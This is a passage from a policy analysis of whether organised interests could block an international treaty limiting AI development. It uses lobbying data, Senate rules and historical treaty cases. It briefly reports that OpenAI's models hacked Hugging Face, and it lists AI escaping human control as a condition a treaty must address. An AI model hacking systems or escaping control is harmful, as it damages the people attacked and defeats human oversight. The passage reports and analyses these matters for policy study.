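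- a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves;
- a substantial limit on the overall pace of AI development, or a pause.

Amodei compared the speed limit on AI self-improvement to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with a deterrent. Governments could count missiles, but nobody has yet agreed on how to measure how fast AI improves itself.

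### The laboratory heads who wanted a slower pace

Amodei published the essay on September 12, days after a researcher left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also called for AI development to slow down. On September 23 Amodei and Altman asked the UN Security Council for international rules, including a system for reporting incidents quickly.

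Amodei and Altman failed to persuade either president to slow AI down. In a telephone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who was on stage, Trump told the audience, "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress." The incident channel looks more like a success for the two men, because it resembles what they asked for at the Security Council. But Bessent had met He earlier that week, so the American proposal was probably ready before they spoke. Their public appeals earlier in the month might have influenced it, although two governments worried about cyberattacks could easily have thought of a hotline themselves.

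Many people in China suspected the companies' motives. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a University of Hong Kong professor who described Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold on to "a vanishing market lead". Amodei's earlier statements had added to the suspicion. At a private lunch with G7 leaders in June, he proposed an American-led coalition on AI that would exclude China, according to *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (PYMNTS, 2026). In September he wanted the United States to coordinate with China but still opposed selling it advanced chips. Wanting to stay ahead of a rival is consistent with agreeing to limits with it, as the United States did in the Cold War, but China would be accepting a limit while it was behind.

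Amodei wanted the government to exempt the leading laboratories from antitrust law so that they could agree on safety standards and limits. Smaller companies objected. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian laboratory Cohere, replied that a few companies from one country shouldn't write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Rich companies can also afford extensive testing more easily. It is reasonable to suspect that such rules would favor the leading laboratories, but a slowdown would hurt them too. OpenAI, for example, said it was putting off its stock market listing while it worked on safety.

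Both companies also promised to give outside evaluators regular access to their offices and systems. Amodei (November 2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project (December 2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If that is right, a company can show good faith by slowing down alone, but it can't delay dangerous capabilities much unless its competitors slow down too.

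### Money in American elections

The largest known sums have gone to super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One of these, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and said it raised $125 million that year. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants one set of national AI rules instead of separate state laws, and it opposes candidates who favour rules it considers too strict. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had set aside about $65 million by February 2026, mainly for state elections.

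On the other side, Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards, hoped to raise at least $50 million and received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026. These figures are minimums because they date from early in the campaign, but the industry committees had far more money than their opponents then.

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) judged that the AI industry's groups did poorly in that month's elections and groups in favour of AI safety did well. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and strong AI legislation became much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. AI doesn't seem to have decided many races outside some local contests and ballot measures, so neither side's donors can claim much credit for the overall result.

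None of this spending was openly about treaties. Candidates argued about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, while the committees focused on state and federal law. An election can change which senators vote on a future treaty, but a donor who wanted to stop California from regulating AI may have had no view on an agreement with China.

Lobbying reports don't settle whether AI companies support international agreements. Meta reported about $26 million in federal lobbying in 2025, Nvidia about $5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. American companies must disclose their total spending and the subjects they raised, but not how much they spent on each subject. The public evidence about international agreements consists mostly of speeches, essays and secondhand accounts of private meetings. These sources show what a company wants others to think it supports,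 which may differ from what its lobbyists ask for.

On domestic law, it is easier to compare Anthropic's lobbying with the public statements of its chief executive, Amodei. He called for government regulation, but an AI bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress disappointed many safety advocates, who considered it weaker than the main bill already there (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, October 2026). Under Anthropic's bill, the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. The bill would still have added federal regulation, so Anthropic's lobbying was less ambitious than Amodei's statements but didn't contradict them.

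OpenAI is harder to judge. Altman welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, while Brockman paid for campaigns against candidates who wanted strict standards. Brockman gave the money personally, and Leading the Future also says it wants federal rules. "A federal framework" can mean strong national standards or a weak law that mainly cancels stronger state laws, and someone can publicly support one without saying which they mean.

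### Chip makers and open-model developers

Nvidia's lobbying largely matches its public position. It wants to sell chips to China and opposes most export controls. It has had mixed success. Trump allowed sales of its H200 chip to China in December 2025, but Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, that sales required a licence, and that China had ordered few. The same week, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres.

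Export controls are domestic law, but they matter in the talks with China because looser controls were among Xi's main requests in September. If Nvidia persuades the administration to relax them without getting anything from China in return, American negotiators will have less to offer in exchange for limits on AI. But if the administration trades them away as part of an AI agreement, Nvidia would benefit, so the company doesn't necessarily have reason to oppose one.

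Some kinds of treaty could harm developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, more than developers of closed ones. A company can withdraw a closed model or restrict who uses it, but it can't recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. A rule requiring developers to control their models after release might therefore amount to a ban on open models.

Clement Delangue, head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, argued for them at the Security Council on the same day that Amodei and Altman spoke. He thought the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face that summer. When its staff tried to use closed American models to defend themselves, safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model. The incident shows that safeguards can get in a defender's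 way, though attackers can use an open model just as freely.

Some governments agree with Delangue. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, told the Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Developing countries made a similar complaint about seabed mining equipment in the 1970s. Open models give such countries a reason to resist an AI treaty even if no company lobbies them.

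### Which of these groups are small?

The best-funded opponents of AI regulation aren't small in the way the L5 Society was. Leading the Future has only a few major donors, but they represent an industry with enormous revenues. Meta and Nvidia are among the world's most valuable companies. Like the drug industry, they are large interests that are also well organised. Anthropic and OpenAI have far fewer employees than Meta, but they too have large revenues and permanent lobbyists.

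Hugging Face comes closer, with a few hundred employees and much less money. But in his speech Delangue was warning about concentrated power, not campaigning to defeat a particular agreement. Effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible, is the nearest equivalent to the space settlers. Like them, its followers expect great benefits from a technology and mostly have no direct financial stake in it. They have had some influence on how people in Silicon Valley talk about regulation, but there is little evidence that they have organised against a treaty. They have also had nothing definite to oppose, since governments haven't put forward a treaty that limits AI.

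Most of the small groups that work on international AI agreements want to restrict the technology. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and ControlAI had modest staffs when they wrote draft treaties, and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI training, relies heavily on volunteers. The Future of Life Institute is much richer because the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin gave it tokens worth about $665 million in 2021. These groups resemble the ETC Group and other supporters of a gene drive moratorium more than they resemble any small technology advocacy coalition.

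Groups campaigning over international AI agreements have been better at collecting signatures than at changing what governments negotiate. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" for AI, meaning uses and behaviours that no country would allow. Governments have not adopted such a list, with less than four weeks left before that deadline.

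## Do the treaty cases predict the politics of AI agreements?

The treaty cases are a better guide to where an AI agreement could fail than to who would stop it. Winning 67 Senate votes would probably be as hard for a treaty limiting AI as it was for the Law of the Sea. But the companies best placed to fight a limit are neither small nor united, and far more people follow AI than followed seabed mining. For now, nobody needs to campaign against an agreement, because the Trump administration doesn't want one.

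### The argument from the cases

Someone who expects a small group to stop an AI agreement could argue as follows:

1. A binding limit on AI would cost a few companies and their investors a great deal.
2. Its main benefit, a lower risk of disaster, would be spread over everyone, so few people would organise to defend it.
3. The agreement would have to pass veto points, above all the Senate.
4. A small, well-organised opposition could therefore stop it.

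The costs would certainly be concentrated. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that their draft would hurt the industry and financial markets and give up the American lead. But unlike the seabed consortia, AI companies already have customers. AI companies also have more money for lobbying and more to lose, though a company with a popular product can survive a ban on bigger ones more easily than a mining company can survive without a mine.

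The companies are also divided, and so are their employees. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. By Falkner's reasoning, such splits give governments more room to act.

A chief executive who supports slower AI development could still welcome an agreement in principle but oppose the limits in its first draft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legal speed limits on AI that improves itself but describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Amodei would back a pause only if governments could verify it and China took part. His company, Anthropic, has argued that democracies must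 keep their lead in computing power.

The claim that hardly anyone would defend an AI agreement is weaker. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI is developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly, with a majority in every party saying "too fast". The Moon Agreement, by contrast, had hardly any defenders outside the lawyers who negotiated it. Olson's theory also predicts that small lobbies have their best chance on obscure questions, and an AI treaty would get heavy news coverage.

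People who dislike the pace of AI may not organise for a treaty. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Of the harms tested, human extinction did the least to make people willing to act. PauseAI's largest protest drew about 300 people in February 2026. Around the same time, a petition with some 1,800 signatures reportedly stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. People seem to organise more readily against a nearby data centre than for a treaty, and a limit on AI training wouldn't necessarily stop a data centre from being built. Companies also have better access to officials. In 2023 they had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission as civil society groups did, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*.

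Delay would also have a different effect for AI. While the Law of the Sea Convention was pending in the Senate, most of the mining consortia gave up. AI companies are likely to grow while an agreement is pending. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects restraint to become politically harder as society comes to depend on AI and investors fund data centres on the assumption that progress will continue. Barnett works at the institute that published Scher and colleagues' draft, but one can accept this argument without sharing the institute's view of the danger.

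### Could an AI agreement avoid the Senate?

The Constitution doesn't require a two-thirds Senate vote for every international agreement. The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement* points out that the Constitution mentions an "Agreement or Compact" with a foreign power separately from a treaty. A president could sign an executive agreement with China, but would still need legal authority over American companies to carry it out.

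Presidents already have some of that power. But the Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic, which the Council on Foreign Relations describes in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, concerned only foreign access. Capping how much computing an American company may use at home would probably take a new law, and most bills need 60 senators to end debate. Forty-one senators could then block the cap, compared with the 34 who could block a treaty, and the House could block it too.

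Supporters can't show anything close to either number today. In September 2026, 17 senators asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China that would include technical verification, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reported that all 17 were Democrats and that they also asked him to consider a mutual pause. Other senators may agree without having signed. Semafor found that opinion on talks with China doesn't divide neatly by party, and the conservative Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers* urged Trump to seek a strong AI treaty. Opinion could quickly divide by party once a specific treaty is associated with a specific president, as happened with the disabilities convention.

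A small opposition could therefore stop an AI treaty, especially one that already divided the parties. It would have more trouble stopping a limit that Congress could pass as a law. In both cases large companies would probably be on its side, so it would be as hard to say who deserved the credit as it was for the Moon Agreement.

### Choosing the legal form

Anyone drafting an AI agreement faces several of the choices that affected the earlier treaties, most obviously whether to send it to the Senate. Submitting it as a treaty gives opponents their best chance to block it, but Nyarko found that treaties last longer than executive agreements. China would have less reason to accept a limit on AI if the next American president could easily drop it.

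A political commitment like the Artemis Accords needs no vote. The administration would still have to report a significant one to Congress, because a 2022 amendment extended the reporting law for executive agreements to significant non-binding instruments. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) describes those duties. But either government can ignore a political commitment, and Scholefield and colleagues cite research that found treaties more effective when they included enforcement mechanisms.

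An agreement backed by an ordinary law looks like the best compromise. Congress could agree in advance to limit debate, as it has for some trade agreements, so that a simple majority of the Senate would be enough. But Congress would have to pass that procedure first, and some members dislike losing control. The Congressional Research Service reports that some members have questioned whether the executive branch may constitutionally make certain trade agreements without Congress's approval. Senators have usually insisted on treaties for arms control, and many would see a limit on AI as arms control.

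### Settling contested terms now or later

The Moon Agreement's negotiators left the mining rules for a later conference, and opponents assumed they would copy the seabed rules. Modern Diplomacy's *The Artemis Accords* (2020), which favours the agreement, also blames the unfinished Article 11 for letting governments fear the worst. The negotiators of Part XI, by contrast, wrote detailed seabed rules for an industry that didn't exist, and had to replace many of them before anyone mined.

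Quartz's *How to regulate AI according to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty* recommends a short, firm text limited to what leaders can accept. The United States and China have so far accepted a dialogue, an incident channel and a vague understanding that humans should be involved in major military operations. A text limited to these points would not limit AI training.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) proposes agreeing on limits now and on the conditions for relaxing them later. The precedent is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments promised to study damage to the ozone layer. They agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke thinks AI moves too fast to wait for limits, so companies would have to obey a cap on computing from the start while a new organisation worked out when it would be safe to raise it.

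This is harder on investors than Article 11, which let mining go ahead before the rules existed, because an AI company would have to stop its largest projects without knowing what would allow it to resume them. But nobody has yet worked out a good test of when advanced AI is safe, and negotiators who invented one to reassure investors might repeat the mistake of the seabed production limits.

### Protecting existing investors

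In 1982 the offer of protected status for "pioneer investors" divided the mining companies, though it didn't satisfy the American government. The nearest equivalent for AI is to let companies keep selling their existing models. Scher and colleagues would allow this, and Barnett expects it to make a limit politically easier.

Limiting training to 10^24 operations would also protect the leaders from competition. Scher and colleagues, who propose that limit, estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times as much. Both companies could keep their models, but a newcomer would need a more efficient method to train a similar one. Finke estimates that China is about seven months behind the United States, and Chinese negotiators would notice that the limit made it hard to catch up.

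Governments could offer latecomers something in return, such as a joint international AI laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues review proposals for one. The Enterprise, the Seabed Authority's own mining company, was meant to serve a similar purpose for developing countries but existed only on paper. A joint laboratory would need money and staff from the start to avoid the same outcome.

### Involving companies in the design of inspections

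*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) argues that governments won't accept limits they can't check, because a country that held back alone could fall behind its rivals. The chemical treaty suggests that companies that help write the inspection rules may then campaign for them. But their help isn't enough if there are too many sites to inspect, which was Mahley's main objection to the biological protocol.

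By that test, training an AI model resembles chemistry, while running one resembles biology. Barnett estimates that the most advanced models take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that a single company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could watch the largest data centres and track new chips from the factory, but they would have little chance of finding every copy of a finished model.

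AI companies have begun to accept outside checks. Anthropic, for example, promised in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to admit outside evaluators. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on September 29, 2026, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

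Companies might design inspections they could easily pass. The chemical industry had a reason to ask for strict ones, because it wanted inspectors to visit its foreign competitors too. American AI companies have a similar reason to want inspectors in Chinese data centres. But their help wouldn't overcome government secrecy, which limited both earlier sets of inspections. Barnett expects governments may refuse to open military data centres, and companies have no power to open them.

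### Providing for amendment and exit

A fixed limit on computing would weaken every year. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. Even at the slowest rate, a company using 10^24 operations could after five years build a model that would take 243 (3^5) times as much computing today. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research, and probably both.

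The parties to an AI agreement would need a quick way to amend it, which would revive the objection that amendments to Part XI of the Law of the Sea Convention could bind the United States without the Senate's consent. The Senate did approve the Montreal Protocol in 1988, even though its parties can tighten limits on listed chemicals by a vote that binds all of them. But American chemical companies supported limits on those chemicals, and AI companies might not support lower limits on computing.

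Exit is harder to design because nobody knows when the danger would be over. Finke examined eight agreements or sets of agreements on weapons and the environment and found none that stated what would have to be achieved before it could end. Their exit clauses mostly deal with a country that wants to leave early. Finke recommends that an AI agreement should work as follows:

- It would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits.
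- The conditions would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe effects on society.
- If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.
- A country could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

Finke bases the four months on the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far. If a country outside the agreement began to catch up, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. The notice period would be shorter than in most agreements, at about the 28th percentile of 86 that other researchers had studied. It would give much less protection against a member that prepared secretly before giving notice.

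The five-year term would make the agreement easier to join, but it would also give opponents a second chance to block it at renewal. They might need to persuade only one important government not to extend it. Finke acknowledges that interested groups would concentrate their lobbying on the renewal, and that companies expecting the agreement to lapse could prepare to expand as soon as it ended. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members, rather than all of them, could decide on the conditions, but the United States and China would both expect to be in that group.

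The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows why people disagree about withdrawal from treaties. Finke considers it a relative success because it limited warships for many years and did not allow early withdrawal. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* treats it as a warning. After Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934, the other countries were left with navies designed around limits that Japan no longer accepted. Both views are fair, because the treaty's two-year notice period kept the limits in place until the end of 1936 but could not secure Japan's support for them.

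### A danger to plan for, or a useful check?

Supporters of limits on AI see small, determined opposition as a danger to plan for. Barnett recommends that governments start tracking chips, developing ways to monitor them and sharing information with rivals before deciding whether to restrain AI. These steps would place little burden on companies now and could make a later agreement easier to reach. Opponents would also have a policy to fight earlier, although a rule on tracking chips may alarm people less than a ban on training.

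Opponents see the same resistance as a useful check. R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, supports talks and crisis channels but wants the United States to avoid binding commitments. It cites Japan's withdrawal and the secret weapons programme that the Soviet Union ran despite the 1972 biological convention. It argues that an honest country would hold back while a dishonest one moved ahead, and that AI has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage that inspectors could measure. R Street doesn't consider computing power, which is at least a partial equivalent but becomes a poor one over time, as less of it is needed for a given ability.

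The seabed case partly supports the opponents, because governments later abandoned most of the rules the companies had fought. But delay can also last for decades, as it did with the Geneva Protocol on chemical weapons.

A lot depends on how harmful delay would be. Delay did little harm between 1982 and 1994 because nobody was ready to mine the seabed. Barnett argues that the effects of delay could be irreversible for AI, since nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a dangerous model has been deleted. An opponent who doubts that such models are coming soon will reasonably prefer to wait for better rules, and the treaty cases provide no evidence about who is right about the technology.

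The treaty cases suggest that one way to judge whether an objector wants a better agreement or none is to see whether it names changes it would accept. In January 1982 Reagan listed the changes to the Law of the Sea treaty that would win American support, which gave other governments a chance to make them. Mahley said in 2001 that no changes to the biological weapons protocol would be enough. R Street's position is closer to Mahley's, because it opposes enforceable limits on AI in general.

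### A hypothetical limit on computing power

Suppose that in 2029 a new American president and China's leader agree to ban training runs above 10^24 operations, the figure Scher and colleagues propose. The agreement lasts five years, requires large groups of chips to be in monitored data centres, and forbids some AI research, but lets companies keep selling existing models. Suppose also that 64 senators support it and 36 oppose it.

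As a treaty, it would fail by three votes. As an ordinary law, it would have four votes more than it needed to end debate in the Senate, and opponents would have to win over five of its supporters to stop it there. The four explanations lead to different expectations about the opposition:

| Explanation | Main opponents | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised minorities | Developers planning larger models, and their investors | After a draft names a limit, and before most people notice it | They block or weaken it, unless supporters organise as well. |
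| Larger interests | Defence agencies and the biggest AI and chip companies | Before the two governments agree on a text | There is no agreement, or only one that suits them. Small groups make little difference. |
| Rules | Any group that can win over the last few senators needed | In committee or on the Senate floor | The treaty fails, but the same limit could pass as a law. |
| Text | Researchers, open-model developers and others harmed by particular clauses | When they read the draft | Opposition fades if negotiators repair those clauses. |

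If the president submitted the limit as a treaty and it failed, all four explanations might seem to fit. The most useful evidence would come from private papers written before the campaign began. If the Defense Department had already advised against any limit, a later wave of letters from AI enthusiasts would deserve little credit for the defeat. If officials favoured the limit until a few companies objected, and discussed those objections in their papers, the case that an organised minority blocked the treaty would be much stronger.

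Negotiators could learn more by changing the text, for example by dropping the research ban but keeping the cap on training. If university researchers then stopped objecting but investors didn't, the wording mattered to the researchers but wasn't the investors' main concern. The negotiators could also replace the cap with rules on how companies divide their computing power between different kinds of work, an option that the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers for American companies. Chip makers would probably lose fewer sales under such rules, so their reaction would show whether they objected to lost sales or to regulation as such.

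If the treaty failed with 64 votes in the Senate and Congress then passed the same limit as a law, the two-thirds rule for treaties would probably explain the failure. However, an election or an AI accident between the two votes could also explain the different result.

A conflict between large and small companies would be especially informative. Suppose the leading laboratories supported the cap because it protected their position, while smaller developers and a club of AI enthusiasts opposed it. If the small groups won, that would count heavily against the view that larger interests decide the outcome. If they lost, that would count against Olson's theory only if they had been better organised than the laboratories and the public.

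China would also provide a comparison, because its government would have to accept the inspections too and American lobbyists have little influence in Beijing. If China rejected inspections of its data centres before the Senate saw the agreement, American opponents could not fairly claim to have stopped it.

Events so far best fit the larger-interests explanation, since the Trump administration rejected international control of AI before any government had drafted a limit. But this timing is only weak evidence that the companies had no influence. They had already been lobbying the administration on domestic rules for months, and an official who opposes those rules doesn't need separate persuasion to oppose a treaty.
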